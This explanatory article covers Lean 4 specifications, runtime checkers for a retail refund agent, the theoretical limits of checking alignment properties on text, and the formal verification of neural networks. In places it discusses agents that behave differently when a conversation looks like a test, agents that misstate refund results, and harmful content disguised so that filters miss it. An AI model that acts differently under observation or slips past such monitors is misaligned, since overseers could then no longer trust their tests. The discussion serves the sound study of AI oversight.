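# From Lean 4 specifications to runtime checks on language model outputs

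## What do a Lean specification and a runtime checker each do?

Lean 4 is a programming language and proof assistant. People use it to write programs, state exactly what those programs should do, and prove that they do it, while a computer checks every step of the proof. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Lean's developers still describe its aim as combining a small, trustworthy proof checker with the convenience of automated tools. Its main users were mathematicians at first, but software engineers now use it too. For example, AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes how the team behind Cedar, a language for access-control policies, proves security properties of Cedar in Lean.

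A specification is a formal statement of the conditions that a program, action or text must satisfy. A runtime checker, or monitor, is a program that examines one output while a system is running and returns a verdict on it. Connecting a checker to a specification is ordinary engineering when the output is a number or a database request, but it is much harder when the output is a paragraph of English from a language model.

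Suppose an online shop uses such a model for customer service. The model writes messages to customers and can issue refunds by making a tool call, which is a structured request to run an external function with named arguments (here, the order, amount and payment method). The shop sets four rules for its agent, meaning the model together with its tools: a refund may not exceed the order's total, the money must go back to the original payment method, the customer must confirm before the refund is issued, and the agent's message must not mislead the customer.

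Researchers already test agents on rules much like these. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models serve simulated customers, requires the agent to list the details of any change to the database and obtain an explicit yes before making it. In the older *τ-bench* (2024), the policy also forbids the agent to make up information that neither the customer nor the tools have provided, so a rule about actions and a rule about wording sit almost side by side. One of the *τ²-Bench* tasks, which *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces, concerns a customer named Chen Silva who received two tablets, wants to return the dearer one, and asks for the $989.70 to go to a credit card. Silva had paid with a gift card. The policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, so the agent has to refuse the credit card. (The shop in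 the running example has no gift-card exception.)

### The amount rule, written twice

Here is the first of the shop's rules in Lean.

```lean
structure Record where
  total : Nat      -- the order's total, in cents

structure Call where
  amount : Nat     -- the refund the agent asks for, in cents

def RefundOk (s : Record) (c : Call) : Prop :=
  c.amount ≤ s.total

def check (s : Record) (c : Call) : Bool :=
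  decide (c.amount ≤ s.total)

theorem check_correct (s : Record) (c : Call) :
    check s c = true ↔ RefundOk s c := by
  simp [check, RefundOk]
```

`RefundOk` is the specification. It is a predicate, a property that holds or fails for a given input. Applied to a record and a call, it gives a proposition, of type `Prop`, which somebody may then prove or refute. For an order of $989.70 and a refund of $1,200, the proposition is well formed but false. `RefundOk` doesn't run, because Lean's compiler generates no code for definitions of this kind. `check` returns a `Bool`, a true or false value that takes up one byte in the compiled program and that the program can act on.

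Lean's two notions of truth are equivalent from a purely logical point of view, according to its reference manual, but they differ in practice. If a program could branch on any proposition, it could branch on the Collatz conjecture. This is the unproved claim that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. A mathematician can state the conjecture in a line, but the statement doesn't provide a way to compute whether it is true.

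The theorem at the end joins the two halves with ↔, which means "if and only if", and it covers every possible record and call, including those no tester would think to try. The proof is short because the rule is simple enough for `decide` to handle. A predicate is decidable when there is a procedure that always stops with the right yes or no. In Lean, a `Decidable` instance for a proposition holds a proof of either the proposition or its negation, and `decide` drops the proof and keeps the yes or no. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that Lean's standard library has such procedures for comparing whole numbers and builds new ones for statements made with "and", "or" and "not". Adding the payment method and the confirmation therefore takes only a few more fields, two equalities, and an "and" between them.

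Lean checks the theorem and compiles the function separately. A component called the elaborator first translates both into a simpler core language. The kernel, a small program that only checks proofs, then confirms that the proof establishes the theorem. The compiler turns `check` into C code and then into an executable. According to Lean's manual, the compiler takes each definition before the elaborator has rewritten its recursion for the kernel, so the code that runs can differ in form from the version used in proofs. A one-line comparison has no such difference, but where one exists, it affects how far people can rely on a compiled checker.

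### The message rule

Now the last of the shop's rules, in the same style.

```lean
opaque Misleads : Record → String → Prop

def MessageOk (s : Record) (m : String) : Prop :=
  ¬ Misleads s m
```

The keyword `opaque` declares a name and its type but hides the definition. One can still prove theorems about a predicate declared this way, such as `MessageOk`. For example, one can prove that an agent that sends only messages satisfying `MessageOk` never sends a misleading one. The theorem is true, but it doesn't help determine whether any actual message satisfies `MessageOk`.

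If the author writes the checker as `decide (MessageOk s m)`, Lean gives an error because it cannot find a `Decidable` instance. Nobody has supplied a procedure for deciding whether `MessageOk s m` holds. There is a way around this error.

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def checkMessage (s : Record) (m : String) : Bool :=
  decide (MessageOk s m)
```

Classical logic holds that every statement is either true or false. Lean can add an axiom of choice, which produces an object from the fact that one exists, and Lean's textbook shows that together they make every proposition "decidable". With the resulting `Decidable` instance in scope, `checkMessage` passes the type checker. The joining theorem also holds, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has a lemma equating `decide p = true` with `p` for any `Decidable` instance. Formally, the message checker is therefore as correct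 as the refund checker.

The definition doesn't run. Without the word `noncomputable`, it fails to compile, and Lean's page on the error attributes such failures to classical instances that contain no executable code. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* describes a "noncomputable" object as one that exists although nobody has a method for working it out. Evaluating the definition inside the proof system also fails. In the reference manual's example, a user applies the `decide` tactic to an unknown proposition, and it stops at the axiom of choice without confirming the proposition.

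This is the smallest example of the gap. Lean accepts the specification, the function has the right type, and a proof shows that the function matches the specification, but there is nothing to execute.

A specification can be precise and still give no way to check it by running code. In a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a contributor tried to define a function that returns true when a given test succeeds for every natural number. Every term in the definition has an exact meaning, but Lean found no decision procedure for it and, with classical logic switched on, no executable code. Removing the `noncomputable` label would achieve little by itself. Mario Carneiro, whose master's thesis describes Lean's type theory, pointed out in another thread of that archive that the label's absence means only that the compiler can generate code, which it can do even for a program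 that loops forever.

An author could replace `opaque` with a real definition, for example that every dollar figure in a message appears in the order record. Lean would then compile a checker and verify a proof that the checker is correct for that definition. Whether the definition captures what the shop meant by "mislead" is a question about English, and the next section explains why meaning is hard to define this way.

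### What a checker can promise, and on what conditions

A checker is sound if it never approves an output that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every output that satisfies it. The refund theorem states both properties, one in each direction of the ↔. *Library Coq.Classes.DecidableClass*, from the related proof assistant Rocq, names the corresponding lemmas `Decidable_sound` and `Decidable_complete`. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that refuses every refund is sound and one that approves every refund is complete. Soundness matters more to a shop worried about losing money, but an incomplete checker will refuse some customers with legitimate claims.

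Specialists in runtime verification, the study of monitors for running systems, use a slightly wider definition. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) call a monitor sound if it is right whenever it accepts or rejects, and they allow it to give no verdict. They prove that if monitors judge a system's whole behaviour, where a run may stop at any point or continue forever, only trivial properties, true of every run or of none, have a monitor that is both sound and complete. The empty run, before anything has happened, already has the property or lacks it, so a complete monitor must give its verdict immediately. Verdicts are final in this setting, so every longer run gets the same verdict.

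The result doesn't apply to the refund checker because the checker only decides whether one finished request may go ahead, given what has happened so far. It doesn't predict the agent's future behavior. Since the decision depends on past events, the checker needs two kinds of input besides the request.

Evidence is the set of facts a checker relies on besides the output, such as a database record or a logged confirmation. In the Lean code it is the argument `s`, and the theorem holds for any `s`, accurate or not. For example, if a data-entry error records a $98.97 order as $989.70, `check` will approve a refund of ten times what the customer paid without violating the theorem.

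History is the recorded sequence of events in a run, and a checker needs it for any rule about order or repetition, such as "The customer must confirm first." The amount rule needs history as well. As written above, it lets the agent refund the full total on Monday and again on Tuesday, because each call on its own is within the limit. A better specification would add up the earlier refunds. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against policies in Lean. The system counts a confirmation only once, and only for the exact action that the customer saw. It never counts text inside a tool's output as evidence.

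The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For the theorem alone, it is small. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the soundness of Lean's logic, the program that checks the proof, and the hardware and operating system underneath. Relying on the compiled checker adds the Lean compiler, the C compiler, and any hand-written code that stands in for a Lean function. The shop also relies on the order database, the code that carries records from it to `check`, and the assumption that no refund reaches the payment system by another path. Finally, someone has to read `RefundOk` and agree that it is the rule the shop wanted.

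### Proofs, tool calls and prose

The size of this burden depends on what the model produces. It is smallest for a mathematical proof written in Lean, because the theorem and proof are already formal and checking them requires no database or log. The kernel only has to confirm that the proof follows the rules. It does not have to determine whether the theorem is true, which no general procedure could do for every proposition. The same applies to a program that comes with a Lean proof of its correctness, except that running the program also requires trusting the compiler.

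Lean's guidance on validating proofs places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to cheat. For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. A person must still judge whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The guidance treats this question separately from the proof's validity, and no kernel can answer it.

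A tool call, such as a refund request, has named fields with definite types, so a specification can refer to them directly and a program can compare them with the record. The hard part is usually collecting the evidence and history and making sure that every call passes through the checker, rather than writing the logic.

Free text has no such fields. Sankar and colleagues state that their system governs only tool calls and that harm in the wording of a reply is outside its scope. In the tablet case, the agent wrote to Silva that it would refund $989.70 to the Mastercard ending in 2732. A program could extract the amount from that sentence and compare it with the order. The amount would pass because the tablet cost $989.70, but this check would miss the error, which is in the refund's destination. A checker on tool calls would catch the error when the agent tried to issue the refund, but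 by then Silva would already have read the promise.

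## Why is it hard to check an arbitrary alignment property on text?

A better program would catch the error in the message to Silva by extracting the card as well as the amount and comparing both with the order. The shop could keep adding comparisons like this, but its rule against misleading messages is broader than any list of them. An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend. People who ask whether a system is aligned usually have in mind whether it is honest, helpful and safe, and these properties are also broader than any list of comparisons.

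Checking an alignment property on text can be hard for several reasons, which writers often conflate. People may disagree about what the property's name means. The answer may depend on facts outside the text. The property may concern a whole conversation, or thousands of them, while the checker sees only part of one. And for some properties, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The boldest published claims are about this last problem, but it matters least for ordinary prose.

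### Words without an agreed definition

Erik Meijer, a programming-language researcher, describes the problem of definition in a talk to software engineers, reproduced in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026). He treats a model as a function that takes a question and returns an answer, with a contract that if the question is proper, the answer is safe. In Lean, such a function has to return the answer together with a proof that it is safe. The contract is easy to write down, but fulfilling it requires proving that the answer is "safe", and "that's not a mathematical property," Meijer says. He thinks this is why so many companies at the conference were selling model judges, which are language models that decide whether a text has a property.

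Meijer's further claim, that it is impossible to write a formal proof that an answer is safe, is too strong. Anyone can define "safe" as "contains none of these 500 words" and prove that a given answer meets that definition, but few people would accept the definition.

People also disagree about which definition to choose. What counts as inappropriate varies between cultures, as Meijer points out in *Guardians of the Agents*, so a filter can carry a cultural bias. Even for "true", fact-checking organizations use their own rating scales, according to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. One scale has six points, another has five and ends in "uncheckable", and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

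The standards fact-checkers share are mostly about procedure. Four of the five commitments in their international code concern how they work, such as naming their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Similarly, a shop that can't define "misleading" can still require its agent to look up an order before mentioning a refund, and a program can confirm the lookup from the log. The agent could still mislead the customer about the order after looking it up.

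An exact definition can also miss what its author meant. In *Guardians of the Agents*, a user asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The obvious specification is that neither file exists afterwards, but a plan that deletes every text file on the computer also satisfies it. The specification must also require that all other files stay unchanged. That one sentence covers everything that should stay the same, but nobody has a similar sentence for everything a message to a customer should leave out.

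Narrow properties are easier to check. The write-up of Meijer's talk defines one called `NoDeletion`, for plans that may read files but never delete them, and proves in Lean that a plan to count the characters in a file has this property whatever the file contains. The proof doesn't show that the agent should be reading that file. Meijer proposes checking an agent's actions but not its words, because words do no harm until a person acts on them. This doesn't help a shop much, because its customers do act on what it tells them. Silva, for example, might spend $989.70 counting on the promised refund.

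### Facts that are not in the text

Suppose the shop defines a misleading message as one that would leave a reasonable customer believing something false about the order. A checker that receives only the message still can't apply this definition.

The text of the sentence "Your refund has gone through" is not enough to establish whether it is true, because the text is the same whether the payment system completed the refund or rejected it. Here the missing evidence is a database record, which the shop can supply.

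Information about the reader is harder to supply. "You can get a refund of $989.70" is true of Silva, who could have the money back on the gift card. But as a reply to a question about a credit card, it would lead Silva to expect the money on that card. Kekatos and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Chan and others, accept as a limit of formal methods that a claim can follow logically from the facts and still mislead, because readers infer more than the facts support. They give similar cases from the news, such as an authentic photograph of a different event, a genuine quotation without its qualifying sentence, and a real statistic attached to the wrong population. Examining the photograph more closely wouldn't help, because it is unaltered and the problem is how it relates to the claim and the context. Similarly, the predicate `Misleads` from the previous section, which took an order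 record and a message, would also need the conversation so far and some account of what the customer knows.

Deception in the stricter sense also depends on what the speaker believes, because to lie is to state something one takes to be false. Suppose a refund fails and the agent writes that it succeeded. If the refund tool wrongly reported success, the agent passed on the tool's error, but if the tool reported failure, the agent may have lied or misread the report. The log shows what the tool reported, but telling a lie from a misreading requires knowing what the model represented as true. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a paper on combining runtime monitors with language models, notes that a monitor has access to a model's outputs and a few internal signals such as probabilities, but not to the full state of its reasoning. A developer who holds the model's weights can record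 much more of its internal activity, but still needs a reliable way to tell from that record what the model takes to be true.

Checking can work well when the facts are on file and the claim is arithmetic. VeriFin, a system described by Kekatos and colleagues, compares financial claims with filed data and passes the comparison to a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. In a test, it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the baseline systems accepted between 6 and 92.

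Even then, a monitor can judge every event in its log correctly and still miss a failure that the log omits. A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains no confirmation from the customer, the customer may never have given one, or the software may have failed to record it. The shop can fail closed on refunds, meaning it refuses them whenever evidence is missing. But a missing record doesn't show that a factual claim is false, and Kekatos and colleagues criticize fact-checking systems that treat "unsupported" as "refuted".

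### What one run can show

Evidence may also be missing because it doesn't exist yet or is in another conversation. Computer scientists have precise terms for this. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

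A safety property, in this technical sense, forbids some "bad thing". If a run violates it, there is a definite point at which the violation happens, and nothing that comes later can repair it. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ:

`σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃ i, ∀ β, σᵢβ ∉ P`

The shop's confirmation rule is an example. The agent breaks this rule as soon as it issues a refund that the customer hasn't confirmed, and a later confirmation doesn't undo the violation. A monitor can therefore detect a violation when it happens. If every refund has to pass through the monitor, it can also block the refund before it is issued. But it can't certify that an unfinished run will stay compliant, because the agent may still break the rule later.

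A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. However a run has gone so far, some continuation still satisfies the property. With α for any finite beginning of a run, the definition is:

`∀ α, ∃ β, αβ ∈ P`

For example, the shop might require that whenever a customer asks for a human, the agent eventually hands the conversation over. A monitor can't confirm a violation from any finite log, because even after a year the agent could still hand the conversation over later. It can't confirm lasting compliance either, because another customer may ask tomorrow. It could confirm a weaker rule, that the agent hands over at least once, as soon as that happened. The usual fix is to add a deadline, such as ten minutes. The rule is then a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite time. It is also stricter than the original, since a handover after eleven minutes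 now breaks it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays valid refunds and no others" combines the safety property that the agent never pays an invalid refund with the liveness property that it eventually pays every valid one. An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property. Much of what people mean by "harmless" is a matter of safety properties, and much of what they mean by "helpful" is a matter of liveness properties, which is one reason monitors are better at preventing harm than at ensuring help.

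A monitor may not be able to check a property even if it is a safety property. "The agent never sends a misleading message" is a safety property because a message can't be unsent. The definition requires the bad thing to happen at a definite point, but it doesn't require that a program can recognize it. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

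Some requirements apply to all of a system's runs taken together, not to each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs. One slow run doesn't show that the limit is broken, because the others may be fast. Another example is noninterference, a confidentiality rule under which the commands of users with high security clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Testing a run against this rule requires comparing it with a run without those commands. The paper calls such a requirement a hyperproperty and defines it formally as a set of sets of runs, each representing a system that complies.

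An important alignment property is that the agent makes the same decision whether or not the conversation contains signs that it is a test. Developers need something like this to hold because they rely on tests to predict how a model will behave with real customers. A single conversation can't establish it. Two conversations that differ only in the signs of testing can reveal a violation if the agent decides them differently, but no number of pairs with matching decisions proves that the property holds. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, we have to compare how often it makes each decision over many repetitions.

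Other hyperproperties are even harder to check. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) explains why with a rule from computer security: every run of a system must look to outsiders like some run that started in a public state. A monitor can never confirm compliance or a violation just by watching the system. If a run has no such counterpart yet, one may still appear later, and even if every run so far has a counterpart, a later run may lack one.

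Chalupa and colleagues solve this by constructing the missing runs. Whoever writes the specification supplies a function that generates at least all the runs that could start in a public state, and if none of these matches the recorded run, the monitor can report a violation. The shop could adapt this to the testing property by giving a copy of its agent the same conversation without the signs of testing and comparing the decisions. Each check would then need at least one extra run, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a sign of testing.

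Hyperproperties also complicate the use of filters, because narrowing a system's behavior can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break a property of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it complies with a rule that they must not depend on the secret. Restricting the system to always output the secret breaks the rule, even though every remaining behavior was possible before. A filter that discards some of an agent's possible replies also narrows its behavior, so it could make the agent treat customers less equally, for instance by discarding approvals more often when the customer writes in unusual English.

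### Where Rice's theorem applies

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on checking properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, illustrates the reasoning with a short program. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program ever calls a certain dangerous function. For any program Q that doesn't contain the function, we could write a new program that runs Q and then calls the function. The new program reaches that call only if Q finishes, so the checker could also determine whether Q finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm solves it for all programs.

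The theorem covers only what a program does, not how its code is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting them.

Rice's theorem therefore matters when a language model's output is code. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script to process refunds in bulk, and the shop requires that the script never refund more than an order's total, whatever the database contains. If the agent may write any program, no checker can approve all the compliant scripts and reject all the others. The shop can still use a sound checker that rejects every script it fails to verify, including some compliant ones. It can also let the script run and apply the refund checker to each request.

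A message to a customer is different because nobody runs it. Suppose messages have at most 1,000 characters, and the order record and the rest of the evidence are fixed. At eight bits per character, there are about 10^2408 possible messages. Because this number is finite, a table could in principle decide any predicate that has a definite answer for each message. Most useful predicates, such as whether the dollar figures match the order, don't need the table.

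The same argument covers scripts below a fixed length, since Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for programs of every length. Nobody can fill in the table for scripts because there is no general method for working out the answers, even though the rule is clear. With misleading messages, the obstacle is that people haven't agreed what the answers should be.

### Published claims that alignment is undecidable

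*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Rice's reasoning to AI. In CSER's summary, a superintelligent system could run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs, which is impossible. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

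CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER added that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A retail agent that can only look up orders and request refunds fits that description, but coding agents don't, because their job is to write and run new programs.

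*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) assumes a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. It proves that no verifier can take an arbitrary AI model and determine whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. For any proposed verifier, one can build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so that if the verifier declares the model aligned, the model produces an unacceptable output.

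The undecidability proof is sound, but it assumes a program that can judge any single output. Such a program would solve the problem for a shop that wants to check a message before sending it. Melo and colleagues describe how to use this judge in a runtime checker, which runs the model, applies the judge to its output, and replaces any rejected output with a stock reply that the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, as long as the model finishes. They don't supply the judge, and they write that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

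Melo and colleagues also propose building only AI systems that are certain to halt. If such a system takes inputs of a fixed size of L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L of them. This test depends on the fixed input size as well as on halting. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program Q for n steps, and print something harmful if Q has finished by then. It halts on every input, but determining whether it will ever print the harmful text means solving the halting problem for Q. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that testing every input is usually impractical. They also warn that an agent that calls a model in a loop may never finish, so the judge may never receive an output, and they suggest limiting the number of steps.

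Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting and finiteness make only a single, fixed system decidable, and that even then the computation can be impractically long. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a guarantee for every possible finite configuration, because it shows that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite.

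These limits are serious for anyone who wants to certify a powerful system once and then trust its successors. They don't prevent a monitor from checking each refund as it arrives, whichever version of the model requested it. Cryptographers have found, however, that under common assumptions a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards can't catch everything harmful, because harmful content can be disguised as innocent text.

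### What different properties require

Ferrando distinguishes monitors that search a model's output for forbidden words or patterns from monitors that enforce the rules of a particular domain. Domain rules vary widely in what a checker needs to enforce them, as these eight properties of the retail agent show. "Trusted state" means records and logs that the agent can't alter. "Interpretation" means working out what text means, either by translating it into a formal language, which introduces its own errors, or by asking a model judge.

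| Property | What a checker needs | What the checker can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The message contains no 16-digit number | The output alone | Yes or no for every message |
| A script written by the agent never refunds more than an order's total | The output alone, with a proof about that script | Yes for scripts with a valid proof; no method settles every script |
| The refund and any earlier ones together stay within the order's total | Trusted state: the order and past refunds | Yes or no before any money moves |
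| The customer confirmed before the refund | Trusted state: the log; also interpretation, if the customer replied in free text | Yes or no, if the log is complete and the interpretation is right |
| The message gives the correct refund amount and destination | Trusted state and interpretation | Yes or no, if the interpretation is right |
| The message does not mislead the customer | Interpretation, trusted state, knowledge of the reader and an agreed definition | An opinion, or an exact answer to a narrower question |
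| The agent decides the same way whether or not the conversation looks like a test | Several runs | A violation, but never compliance |
| The agent does not state what it represents as false | The model's internals and interpretation | From the log alone, only that a message contradicts a tool's result |

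## What has formal verification of neural networks achieved, and where does it stop?

The shop could stop checking its agent's messages if somebody proved, before the model went into service, that it never writes a bad one. Once trained, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, and researchers have built tools that prove statements about such functions for every input in a region. But the statements are much narrower than "this model never misleads a customer", and faster tools would remove only some of these limits.

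### The standard query

A verification query consists of a network N, a set X of inputs and a condition C on the outputs. The tool has to prove

`∀ x ∈ X, N(x) satisfies C`

or find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output breaks the condition. X is usually a box, meaning that each number in the input may vary within its own interval. C is usually a set of linear inequalities, which compare weighted sums of the outputs. In the most common query, X contains every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel, and C requires the score for the photo's correct label to stay above all the other scores. Researchers call this property local robustness.

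These queries would be easy if networks computed only weighted sums, because a weighted sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. But networks also contain nonlinear functions, most commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each ReLU is therefore in one of two states, so a network with n of them can behave in up to 2ⁿ different ways inside one box.

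Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and its output is

`y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)`

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.3. At the four corners of the box, y is either 0 or 0.2, which is within the bound but doesn't prove it for the points in between. The formulas use a for x₁ − x₂ and b for x₁ + x₂ − 1.

**Exact solving.** A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the first ReLU, it uses a variable r for the output and a switch s that must be 0 or 1:

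`r ≥ 0,  r ≥ a,  r ≤ 0.2·s,  r ≤ a + 0.2·(1 − s)`

Setting s to 1 forces r to equal a, and setting it to 0 forces r to be zero, so the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. With a second switch for the other ReLU, the solver finds that the true maximum of y is 0.2. Two switches are easy to handle, but each additional switch doubles the number of combinations. We can't expect a fast method that works for every network, because researchers can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be hard, as a query about a network with one hidden layer.

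**Interval bounds.** A method that takes less computation replaces every number with a range and pushes the ranges through the network. Both a and b lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU returns something between 0 and 0.2, and y is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. a reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and b only when x₂ is 0.6, so they cannot both reach it at once. The interval method does not account for both terms depending on the same x₂.

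**Linear relaxation.** This method keeps track of the dependence by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints, which is 0.5(z + 0.2). Applying this to both terms gives

```
y ≤ 0.5(a + 0.2) + 0.5(b + 0.2)
  = 0.5(a + b) + 0.2
  = x₁ − 0.3
  ≤ 0.3
```

The x₂ in a cancels the x₂ in b, and the claim follows. The exact method leads to the same line if the switch s may take any value between 0 and 1, since adding the last two of that method's inequalities gives 2r ≤ a + 0.2.

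Branch-and-bound can prove the claim y ≤ 0.25, which is true but which the relaxation alone can't prove. The tool can split the problem by the sign of a. If a is negative or zero, the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.2. If a is positive, the first term equals a, but the bound is still 0.3, so the tool splits this case by the sign of b. When b is negative or zero, y equals a, which is at most 0.2. When b is positive, y equals a + b, or 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 0.2. These three cases cover the whole box and prove the claim. For a false claim such as y ≤ 0.15, the search would find a counterexample, such as x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5.

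Interval and relaxation methods are sound but incomplete without splitting. Splitting makes them complete, but the computation required can grow exponentially. The best current tools therefore use linear relaxations to settle many cases at once and branch-and-bound for the rest.

### What the tools can verify

Since 2020, the field has held an annual competition in which the organizers run every tool on the same queries, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round, which had thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries (94%), proving 1,982 statements and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

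| Network | Parameters | Statement to prove | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys a rule over a range of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A photo keeps its label if every pixel value may change by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
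| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | A sign keeps its label under small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | A photo keeps its label under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | A photo keeps its label when one or more pixels change | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those statements let only a single pixel vary. It proved only 123 of 200 statements about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and their attention mechanism contains more kinds of nonlinear function than a plain ReLU network. The benchmark's designers made these transformers easier to verify by cutting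 layers and attention heads and replacing one type of normalization with another. The resulting models label only about 60% of photos correctly. But the designers also removed the statements that a basic method could prove, so the 62% success rate covers only the harder ones.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer statements. But a wrong answer of "proved" would probably go unnoticed on this benchmark, because the designers had filtered out nearly all the statements with known counterexamples. The organizers penalized ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

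Researchers have tried similar methods on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are words and word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The test checked whether the model's next token stays the same under every change to those numbers within a small radius. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified this for 40% of 50 samples.

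Even that figure rests partly on testing. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. At 2.0, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no errors, which is good evidence but not proof that there are none. The statement also covers only one token, while a refund message might contain a hundred, and each token the agent writes becomes part of the input for the next.

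Verifiers can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, incurred 94 penalties in the main track, and α,β-CROWN incurred one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries and incurred none. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so anyone relying on one of its proofs would have to trust a large program that a language model wrote.

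Rounding is another source of error. Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so a network may break a condition very slightly on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 organizers fixed a reference version of the software for running the networks. They also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 0.0001, but did not let these overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because no choice of software can settle such borderline cases for every computer. In the longer term, they want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

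### What TorchLean proves, checks and assumes

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean 4. The framework is meant to ensure that the network a verifier analyzes is the same one that runs. Developers usually train a model in one program, export it to a file, and give the file to a verifier. If the export changes how the network treats the edges of an image, for example, the verifier may prove a theorem about the wrong function. TorchLean instead defines the network once, as a graph of operations with exact meanings, and uses that graph both to run the network and to compute bounds.

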